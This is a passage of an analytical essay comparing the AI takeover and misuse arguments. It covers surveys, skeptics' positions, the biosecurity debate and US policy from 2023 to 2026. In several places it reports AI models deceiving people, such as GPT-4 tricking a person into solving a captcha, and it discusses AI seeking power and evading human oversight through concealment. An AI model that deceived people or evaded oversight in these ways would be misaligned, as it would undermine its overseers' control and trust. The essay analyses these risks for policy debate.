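Safer assumptions usually support a weaker conclusion, as Carlsmith's table shows within a single argument. His first four premises give a 13.5% probability that AI systems seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage. Reaching an existential catastrophe takes two more premises, which lower the probability to 5.1%. Carlsmith calls the gap between the two outcomes "very big". A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. One estimate he cites put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion, and the pandemic did not reduce people's control over their future.

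The misuse argument has a similar gap, since far fewer people accept the extra premise needed to get from mass harm to extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of an attack with an engineered disease that kills millions of people, and a 1% chance that such an attack would end humanity. The probability of extinction by this route is 0.2%. A health minister has ample reason to act on the 20% risk. A philosopher who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than any other disaster may still care more about the takeover argument, even if takeover is unlikely.

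The two conclusions also justify different policies, and the misuse argument wins support for a narrower set. Someone who accepts only M1 to M4 has reason to support safeguards on public chatbots, checks on orders for dangerous biological materials, and better defenses for computer networks. None of these measures implies that people should stop building more capable AI, since a developer could keep a dangerous model away from the public. But a superintelligent system that seeks power could be dangerous inside the laboratory, before any outsider has used it. In 2025 Carlsmith supported the much stronger policy of preventing anyone from developing superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

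### Agreement without shared reasons

Two people may still support the same measure for different reasons. The political philosopher John Rawls asked how a society could be stable when its members hold incompatible religious and moral doctrines. His answer, developed in the 1980s and in the 1993 book *Political Liberalism*, was an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons found in their own doctrine. Rawls distinguished this from a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while neither side can win. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other on those terms, and either side would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough.

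The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest arrangement in 1995. In an "incompletely theorized agreement", people settle a particular case or rule without resolving the theory behind it. For example, people can pass a law to protect endangered species even if some think humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They don't have to decide who is right. Rawls wanted agreement on the basic principles of a society, but Sunstein thought judges and legislators often do better to avoid such principles and agree on what to do in the case before them.

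In their 2021 article *Bridging the Gap*, AI governance researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to the divide between researchers who emphasized near-term problems with AI and those who emphasized long-term ones. They proposed that the two camps cooperate on selected policies that both had reason to want, while keeping their separate views about what mattered most.

People who disagree about what goals AI systems will have can plausibly still agree on testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Someone worried about terrorism wants to know whether a model would help a novice attack people, while someone worried about takeover wants to know what the model could do if it acted against people itself. The tests overlap because Carlsmith lists hacking and biological weapons among the means that a power-seeking system might use.

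The two arguments fit Sunstein's model imperfectly. His defenders of endangered species may have no reasons in common, but many people who accept the takeover argument also accept M1 to M4. They can sincerely argue for a test on misuse grounds while having a second reason that their allies reject. This makes agreement easier to reach but uneven, because if the misuse argument failed, they would still have a reason to support the test and their allies would not.

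Such an agreement could break in several ways. If experiments found that AI gives attackers very little help, or if defenses improved until M4 was false, the people who cared only about misuse would want to drop the tests. The details of a rule can also divide its supporters. A filter that stops strangers from asking about pathogens satisfies someone who fears terrorists, but it does nothing about a model that seeks power while its own developers are using it. If a rule became expensive, the people who feared a trillion-dollar disaster would probably abandon it before the people who feared the end of human control. An ally who comes to think that "misuse" was a pretext for slowing AI down may also stop believing the evidence about misuse.

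### Premises, trust and vividness

The explanation so far rests on the assumption that people reject an argument because they doubt one of its premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze what guests said about AI risk on Lex Fridman's interview podcast between 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, and a third combined the results. The models also filled in premises that guests left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

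This produced 1,943 conclusions. Pessimistic ones rested on an average of 5.85 premises, optimistic ones on 5.47 and neutral ones on 5.33. This fits the idea that alarming conclusions need more premises, but the difference is small. If 80% of people independently accepted each premise, the extra 0.38 of a premise in pessimistic arguments, compared with optimistic ones, would reduce the number who accept the whole argument by about 8%. Koçak and colleagues also suggest that pessimists may have felt obliged to argue at greater length. The pessimistic conclusions include some about jobs and relationships, so these averages do not compare takeover with misuse.

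The kind of premise mattered more. Koçak and colleagues paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the two sides settled everything else. Claims about what causes what made up 40% of these roots but only 29% of the premises in the arguments. Forecasts made up 26% of the roots and 11% of the premises, while facts about the present made up 19% of the roots and 39% of the premises. Values accounted for only 11% of the roots. In one pairing, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

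That is roughly what we would expect if different premises cause the dispute. T1 is a forecast, and T3 and T4 are claims about what training and goals will cause. People who agree about every present-day fact can still disagree about all three. But the study records the reasons guests gave in public, and people sometimes find reasons for opinions they already hold. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argued as they did. They cite an earlier project in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months. Those experts also disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and their views barely converged.

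Field's survey covers disagreement that is less clearly argued. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% responded, and two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

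At least a quarter of the respondents must therefore have endorsed concern about catastrophe without endorsing the claim about drives. Since 43% said that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, many also seem to have agreed with both that statement and the one endorsing concern, although the two are in tension. Sunstein's idea predicts this pattern of more agreement on a practical conclusion than on the reasons for it. But "should be concerned" is vague, and respondents could agree with it without committing to anything.

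Field suggests that skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from rejecting the premises. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to learn these terms, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program in which Field conducted the survey. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

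Field also tested persuasion directly by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts and measuring opinions before and afterwards. One text was by Stuart Russell, the coauthor of a standard AI textbook, another came from Joy's 2000 essay, and a third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. None of them changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, though respondents found Russell's text slightly more convincing than the others. This might reflect trust in an eminent colleague, but the texts also made different arguments, and the survey did not measure trust separately.

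The fourth text, the baseline, was a magazine article about a technique for blocking malicious use of AI. It did not mention AGI or extinction, so the experiment allowed a rough comparison between misuse and more ambitious arguments. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, and groups that small could reveal only a large difference in persuasion.

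## 2023–2025: Which AGI skeptics agreed, and on what terms

Field's respondents chose from fixed answers, which reveal little about their reasoning. The best-known AGI skeptics wrote essays and gave interviews that show more clearly which premises they accepted. Several accepted most of the misuse argument, but they had different crimes in mind, and some opposed the restrictions on AI models that other supporters of the argument wanted.

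### Mediocre AI

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the neural networks that Hinton championed, publicly shared the concern. He also signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Some readers thought he had changed his mind about AGI. Marcus replied that he had not, and that his near-term worry was a different one he called "MAI risk", where the M stood for "mediocre".

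A mediocre AI system, in this sense, is unreliable, but huge numbers of people use it and companies connect it to other software. A startup called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 tricked a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and Marcus thought a criminal could cause "all kinds of mayhem" with that ability. He gave "a single idiot with the nuclear codes" as an extreme example of power without intelligence.

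Marcus relied on a new report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that language models would help criminals write convincing phishing messages faster and in larger numbers, and help terrorists find information on subjects such as financing. Marcus also thought that terrorism combined with mass propaganda might lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than Covid. He did not describe the steps in between, and said that nobody had any idea how likely this was.

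Marcus's argument is much stronger for fraud than for pathogens, at least while models remain mediocre, because fraud can succeed even when most attempts fail. If a fraudster sends 10,000 messages and only one in a thousand fools anybody, there are still ten victims, and the failed messages cost almost nothing. But if a beginner follows a chatbot through 20 laboratory steps, each with a 95% chance of working, the chance that all 20 work is about 36%, and the beginner may not know which one failed.

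Marcus warned about misuse without asking people to drop the takeover argument. He wrote that people should stop worrying "(just)" about Skynet, and he called existing models a "dress rehearsal" for future systems that might be harder to control. When a Google researcher asked him to rank AI against other dangers, he answered that doctors should work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

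The security expert Bruce Schneier reached a similar position that year. He had signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he wrote that he should learn not to sign group statements. He still thought catastrophic risk from AI and robots was worth worrying about, because these systems act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks". In a class break, one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind. This concern is about attackers and shared software, and it would apply even to machines with little intelligence.

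### How much does AI add?

Marcus named several dangers without estimating how much AI added to them. Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues took up that question in February 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper examined models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. After releasing such a model, a developer cannot recall it, monitor its use, or stop people from training away its safeguards. President Joe Biden had ordered a report on the benefits and risks of these models, and restrictions were a real possibility. Most of the group worked at universities, but some worked for companies that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

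They proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of any one kind of misuse, and worked through two examples.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states search code for flaws | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk, without open models | Automated tools have found flaws for years, and an attacker needs only one | People used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
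| 3. Existing defenses | Layered security, scanning one's own code, rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Users can tune a model to depict a particular person and pass it to non-experts; several incidents caused clear harm |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Some models run on a phone, so containing them is not feasible; acting against specialized versions and distribution is |
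| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Released models stay in circulation, and images can spread on encrypted services |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images, so the method did not always favor open models. They also separated threats that people tend to lump together as "cybersecurity risk", such as writing malware and finding software flaws, which need separate analyses.

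Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and judged six incomplete. The study on biological weapons identified the threat and covered existing defenses at least in part, but left out the other four steps. An open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be an attacker's main obstacle, which is a reason to doubt M2 as well as M3. They said the six studies could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, but did not say the studies were wrong.

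This puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is reasonable for a model that is already public but less reasonable for one nobody has tested, because a lack of evidence at step 4 may only mean that nobody has looked. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not deal with "unknown unknowns" and did not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

A model's added risk also depends on what the model is compared with. If each new model raises some risk by 5% over the model before it, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases raise the risk by 63%. A regulator who always compares a model with its predecessor would never find a reason to act. Comparing the model with a world without language models would avoid this problem, but would be less useful for judging whether withholding this particular model would help.

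A footnote set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios." The six steps would have been little help in assessing them. With fraud or bioterrorism, one can subtract the risk that already existed, but no earlier technology could take power from people on its own initiative. Almost all of the takeover risk would therefore count as marginal risk, and the dispute would be about whether it exists at all.

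### Misuse as a normal problem

In April 2025, Sayash Kapoor and another of the 25, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They called the usual description of superintelligence incoherent, and they expected people and organizations to stay in control even as AI became far more capable.

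They accepted much of the misuse argument. "The risk of bioweapons is real," they wrote, and bioterrorists would probably find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. They disagreed mainly about M4 and what to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that developers cannot solve the misuse problem by training a model to refuse bad requests, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model does not have. For example, an attacker who wants to trick an employee of a large company might collect public information from social media, pick a target, ask a model for a persuasive email, and use the password the victim gives away. A marketing department might request a very similar email. Only the attacker's own program combines the steps into a crime. A model strict enough to refuse every step would be useless to honest customers, and a looser one would help the attacker.

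They therefore wanted the main defenses "downstream" of the model, at points an attack has to pass through. For phishing, that means email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, it means checking who buys dangerous materials and equipment. They still saw some value in training models to refuse, because it slows casual attackers.

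The phishing example suits their argument because persuasive emails are among the most ordinary things people ask chatbots for. Detailed questions about making a dangerous virus more transmissible are rare, and a developer could refuse nearly all of them while inconveniencing only a few thousand scientists, some of whom could apply for special access. The lack of context is still a problem in biology, because an attacker can split a project into innocent-looking questions, but it seems less hopeless than with email.

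Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about existing defenses may be true of each attempt but not of the total number that succeed. They wrote that whatever works against bioterrorism now will work against bioterrorism with AI, which makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than "an internet risk". Suppose screening stops 99% of attempts. If ten people try, the expected number who get through is 0.1. If a thousand people try because AI has made it feasible, the expected number is ten, even though the screening is just as good. M4 requires defenses to grow with the number of capable attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor did want more investment in defenses.

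Narayanan and Kapoor treated misalignment differently, calling it the most speculative of the catastrophic risks. They call a risk speculative if research might show that the true risk is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course or not, and better measurements could show which. A 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that have not happened yet, and no measurement can remove it.

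Narayanan and Kapoor expected something like that for the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Long before anyone gave a system that much responsibility, it would have had simpler jobs. A robot told to fetch paperclips quickly might steal them or break traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This answers T5 more than T3, because the claim is that people would notice. A system that behaves well until it has enough power would pass the early tests, and they knew that researchers had already seen some deception in leading models. They regarded deception as an engineering problem that better tools for inspecting models would help to solve.

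Some of their objections were about political legitimacy. They held that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 did so because its justifications were unconvincing to anyone who did not share its "unstated premises". This is good evidence that arguments lose support when their premises are doubtful, although it comes from two participants in the dispute. It also suggests why arguing from misuse instead of takeover might not have satisfied them. M1 to M3 are easier to accept, but justifying a ban on releasing open models also requires the premise that nothing less restrictive would work.

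They classed such bans as nonproliferation, which they defined as limiting who can get powerful AI, and opposed them. They argued that the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread, and that if everyone relies on a few companies' models, one leak or shared flaw affects everybody. They preferred resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and limit the damage. They hoped that people on all sides could support most resilience policies, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, and better defenses against known threats. But they admitted that promoting open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed, and they did not think compromise would work on that question.

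### What changed by 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI's new model GPT-5 disappointed many users, and interest in the "normal technology" essay rose. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned these new readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor were predicting that societies would change slowly in response to better models, not that models would stop improving.

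The slow adoption that Kapoor and Narayanan predict does little to slow down criminals. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labor market but not of risk, and argued that AI systems develop dangerous abilities that even their developers don't expect. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). A hospital needs years to reorganize its work around a new tool, but they conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They based their confidence about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on society's ability to improve that balance.

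Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence was the history of computer security. For years, anyone could download tools that found software flaws automatically, at a scale no person could match, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Defenders had not always been ahead, though. For a while in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan thought AI might upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies were at real risk. This view is noticeably less confident than the 2024 analysis, in which the finding of low marginal risk depended on defenders keeping their advantage.

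They still opposed broad restrictions on releasing models, because open models were only months behind the best closed ones. A restriction could gain a few months at most, and a government that wanted more time would need ever stronger powers over what people publish. But they accepted voluntary testing before release, even if it slowed the release, as a modest step that could give defenders time to prepare.

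In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization called STABL and updated their position. They called advanced AI transformative, expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research. They planned to measure progress toward that automation to get early warning of it. So far they had seen a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

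Kapoor and colleagues' opinion of AI's abilities had moved closer to that of people who fear takeover, but they did not adopt the takeover argument. They criticized both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every human and institutional obstacle. They treated alignment as one defense in a "broad portfolio" and called resilience the most neglected. Their preferred defenses were much the same as in 2025.

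A critic writing as oliviahelens objected in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. The critic also disputed the asteroid comparison, arguing that the danger from AI is more like that of nuclear war because it depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI and on what attackers choose to do. The critic considered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI would only have to lower the skill needed to make a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed bioweapons in one paragraph of a very long essay.

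The objection to the paperclip example is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor expected organizations to test systems in minor roles before trusting them with important ones. Oliviahelens answered that companies in a race have a reason to skip steps, and that the American armed forces were already using AI widely. Oliviahelens still thought resilience and decentralization might be the right policies even if the theory behind them was wrong. The two sides could therefore agree on better defenses without agreeing on what AI is, much as Sunstein described.

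### Skeptics who refused

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, and Andrew Ng, a cofounder of the AI research team Google Brain, both attacked warnings about catastrophe as self-serving. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, recounts that in October 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". He thought they wanted regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. Ng called the idea that AI could drive humans to extinction "massively, colossally dumb" and said large companies were spreading it because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

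Klippenstein thinks they may be right about the companies' motives, but points out that they had interests too. Both were prominent advocates of open models, and a law requiring a license to release a powerful model would hurt companies that give models away more than those that rent access to them. Neither side's interests show whether the warnings are true.

The misuse argument was in one respect a greater threat to supporters of open models than the takeover argument. If a model might seek power for itself, keeping its weights secret does not make it safe, so the takeover argument also counts against the closed systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. But secrecy looks like the obvious remedy when the danger is a criminal with a downloaded copy. LeCun and Ng could therefore have dismissed superintelligence entirely and still had a reason to resist restrictions that other people justified by the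 risk of misuse.

The computational linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru refused for a different reason. They held that both hopes and fears about superintelligence distract from harm that companies are already doing. With two coauthors, they had written a well-known 2021 paper comparing language models to "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without understanding them. Within days of the Future of Life Institute publishing the letter that Marcus signed, the same four wrote that it was about imaginary dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted rules requiring those companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media.

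Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that even "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies, existing or about to exist, which is a more basic objection to AGI than doubt about its timing. On this view, asking what "AI" as such will do to us is a mistake, because the term covers unrelated products and hides the people who sell them. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that engineers should build tools with defined purposes. Gebru and Bender, unlike LeCun, wanted much more regulation of AI companies.

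Neither of them denied that people misuse language models. The 2021 paper warned that extremists could use automatically written text to fill message boards and attract recruits. Like the misuse argument in general, this warning involves a malicious person, a task that used to take labor, and a machine that removes most of that labor. But they rejected putting hypothetical disasters ahead of harm that the people affected could already describe.

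Melanie Mitchell's position lies between theirs and Marcus's. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. She rejects T3, and she also objects to T1 because she doubts that general intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. Neither view commits her to a position on whether a chatbot would help a terrorist, so it would be wrong to count her as a convert to the misuse argument or as an opponent of all of it.

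### Fraud or pathogens

"Misuse" covers crimes that have little in common. Marcus wrote mostly about fraud, propaganda and terrorism. Kapoor and colleagues found seven kinds of misuse in the literature on open models: biological weapons, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, targeted phishing, disinformation, faked sexual images of adults, and sexual images of children. The US Department of Homeland Security's list, as Klippenstein summarizes it, also included radicalizing extremists and tampering with AI systems.

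People who accept the misuse argument about fraud concede little. M1 is obvious, because there are many thieves. M2 requires only that thieves lack time or fluent English. The police can count the victims, so nobody has to argue from hypothetical scenarios. But fraud does not threaten civilization, and it hardly justifies stopping the release of a model.

An engineered pathogen could do enormous harm, but all four premises are harder to establish for it than for voice-cloning fraud. Few people want to cause a pandemic, and those who do may lack a laboratory as well as knowledge. No such attack has happened with AI's help, so the evidence has to come from experiments and expert judgment. A politician who promises to act on "misuse" might mean either crime. The two also need different remedies, such as labels on synthetic media and stronger bank security for fraud, and checks on orders of synthetic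 DNA for pathogens.

By 2026, some people who thought a robot takeover was a remote possibility had come to worry about AI being used to create pathogens. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), the economist Noah Smith explained why he had become more afraid. In 2023 he had argued that language models were not going to destroy the human race, because all they could do was talk. He later decided he had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and that a model that writes and runs code can do far more than give advice.

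Smith is not an AGI skeptic. He has always expected something more intelligent to replace or succeed humanity eventually, but he doubts that a hostile takeover will happen soon. To do without people, an AI would have to control mining, chipmaking and robot manufacturing, and robots were still fairly crude. He also expects an AI capable of all that to see that peaceful coexistence is a better choice than genocide, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This last argument is a fairly weak objection to T4, because it assumes that a pattern among humans would hold for machines.

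Smith considered whether an AI could starve people by disabling the software that runs farm machinery. He worried less about this because several companies make AI, so people could probably use a different system to repair the damage. His greatest fear was bioterrorism. He imagined one person who removes the safeguards from a nearly state-of-the-art model, has it design a hundred viruses, and then has it hack into automated laboratories to make and release them. Each virus would be ten times as contagious as Covid and kill 90% of the people it infected.

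Smith admitted that he was not a biology expert and did not know whether this was possible, and said he planned to ask experts. His story requires more than the misuse argument normally does. The laboratories must run without people, the simulations must predict how a virus behaves in a human body, and the hacking must succeed almost everywhere. The AI also does nearly all the work, rather than just advising a novice. An AI that could do this would satisfy much of T1, even though a human terrorist supplied the goal.

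### The biologists disagree

Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on a computer and develops AI tools for designing proteins, thought Smith was badly wrong. Belshaw quotes his reply in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (2026). Wilke accepted that an AI-designed biological agent might one day be used to do some harm. He thought the toll might reach hundreds or a few thousand people, and that an attacker with a fertilizer bomb might also come close to that. He was "quite confident" that an attack killing millions was not a concern for at least a few decades.

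Wilke's main reason was that deadly viruses tend to spread less easily. The common H3N2 flu attaches to cells high in the airway and spreads easily between people. The H5N1 bird flu attaches deep in the lungs, where it does more damage but is harder to cough out. Nobody has done the basic science needed to combine the lethality of one with the contagiousness of the other. He considered it religious faith to expect an AI to work this out without long and expensive experiments.

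He also argued that a virus kills fewer people overall if it kills too many of those it infects. Covid was mild enough for many people to ignore and could spread before they felt ill, so it reached almost everyone. Wilke called it "near perfect" as a pandemic virus and doubted that anyone could design something worse.

The point about experiments is a serious objection to Smith's scenario however clever the AI is, because if the data do not exist, somebody has to collect them. The trade-off between lethality and spread is weaker evidence because it is only a tendency among viruses. Smallpox spread for centuries while killing around three in ten of the people it infected. Even if Covid marks the upper limit, which would refute Smith's fear of extinction, it killed millions of people, and any government would want to prevent another disaster on that scale. Wilke's reassurance therefore depends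 mostly on his judgment that designing such a virus is "virtually impossible" for now.

The virologist Angela Rasmussen was also impatient with stories like Smith's. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she described the "scenarios" popular in biosecurity as speculative fiction, which people usually offer when they have no evidence. AGI skeptics make the same complaint about takeover. The misuse argument seemed to need no speculation about minds, but a different group of experts objected to its speculation about viruses.

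Other virologists were more worried. Jason Kaelber, who designs viruses at Rutgers University, named Wilke as one of the AI experts whose dismissiveness "fosters a complacency". But he also rejected the idea of a superintelligence inventing a virus that ends civilization. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), Kaelber argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, including which species they infect. The tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, and anyone who wants to make one still needs access to vital parts of the biology supply chain.

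Kaelber's best evidence is that the success rate for proteins designed to attach to a chosen target rose, by his account, from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half by 2025. A team that would once have expected to test around a thousand designs to get one that worked would now expect to test two, which is feasible for a small group. The amount of testing no longer limits such work to large organizations. A team still needs a laboratory and training, so the change makes M3 more plausible for a skilled team than for Smith's lone terrorist.

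The viruses scientists had made with AI by then fit Kaelber's account better than Smith's. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* (2026) reported that researchers had created real viruses new to science. These viruses infect bacteria and are more than 90% similar to existing ones.

Kaelber considers specialized design tools more important than chatbots for this kind of biology, but most of the proposed safeguards apply to chatbots. He therefore doubts that slowing down the leading companies' models, or adding stronger safeguards to them, would hold back biological threats as well as it might hold back hackers. He mainly recommended getting better at stopping pandemics of known viruses. Wilke, who thinks the danger from AI is negligible, wanted nearly the same things: early detection, vaccines, antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air.

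## 2023–2025: What governments accepted and enacted

In 2023, the head of an AI company described to American senators the possibility that AI could help someone cause a pandemic. Senators of both parties took it seriously from then on, although biologists were still arguing in 2026 about how much AI could help.

### A warning about biology

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on July 25, 2023. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, misinformation and copyright disputes were already occurring. Within two or three years, he wrote, people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Later, autonomous systems might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity. He asked the senators to concentrate on the second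 group, which he said posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023).

Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could supply the harder steps in making a biological weapon. Amodei said that some of these steps required knowledge that was not on Google or in textbooks. This defends M2 against the objection that dangerous information was already easy to find online, as the National Academies committee had reported in 2004. The models of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the trend, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

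The senators had to take much of this on trust, because Amodei only outlined the findings and offered private briefings. That was sensible for a study of how to make weapons, but it meant outsiders could not check M3.

Amodei also took the takeover argument seriously. He had signed the public statement on extinction, and he told the senators that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" but were at least potentially real. He thought their "abstract and distant nature" made them hard for policymakers to approach, and that it might be best to work on nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". So at least one influential advocate of the misuse argument emphasized it partly because he expected the takeover argument to be hard to act on. Because he said so openly, it is hard to argue that he was concealing his concern about takeover.

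His proposals addressed both misuse and AI takeover. He wanted a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, with biology, computer systems and radiological materials as the top priorities, and he suggested that the same tests could measure whether a system could escape control. He also warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, which he attributed to the difficulty of controlling AI systems rather than the danger of terrorists.

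Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, testified at the same hearing. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) began by saying that leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human level, which they had once thought was decades or centuries away. An AGI skeptic would have rejected that opening claim. Senators from both parties focused on the possibility of a biological attack, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). One hearing can't show that they did so because the misuse argument's premises were easier to accept, since Amodei had also given them a date, a weapon and a study.

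### "Existential" without a takeover

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers both arguments in one sentence, which refers to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories said they were especially concerned about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

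The declaration committed its signatories to very little. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies that could differ from country to country, and to meet again in 2024. The declaration did not require companies to test anything. Governments that disagreed about takeover could sign because naming it added no obligation, so their signatures are weak evidence that they believed it could happen.

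US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London on the day the summit opened (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She said that people often used the phrase "existential threats of AI" for enormous cyberattacks and for AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. Many people who used that phrase meant takeover, which she did not mention. She kept the takeover argument's conclusion, that AI could endanger "the very existence of humanity", but supported it with examples of misuse. She did not explain how a weapon that endangered millions of people could cause human extinction.

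Harris then widened the meaning of "existential" further. She suggested that the word also applies to the harm suffered by an older man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted "AI safety" to include all of these. This gave people like Gebru and Bender a reason to support the same program as people who feared bioterrorism. But if "existential" covers every harm that ruins a life, it no longer distinguishes AI takeover from those other harms.

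Harris also announced that the United States had set up an AI Safety Institute to develop standards for testing models.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days earlier, on October 30. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks:

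- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in software
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or concealment

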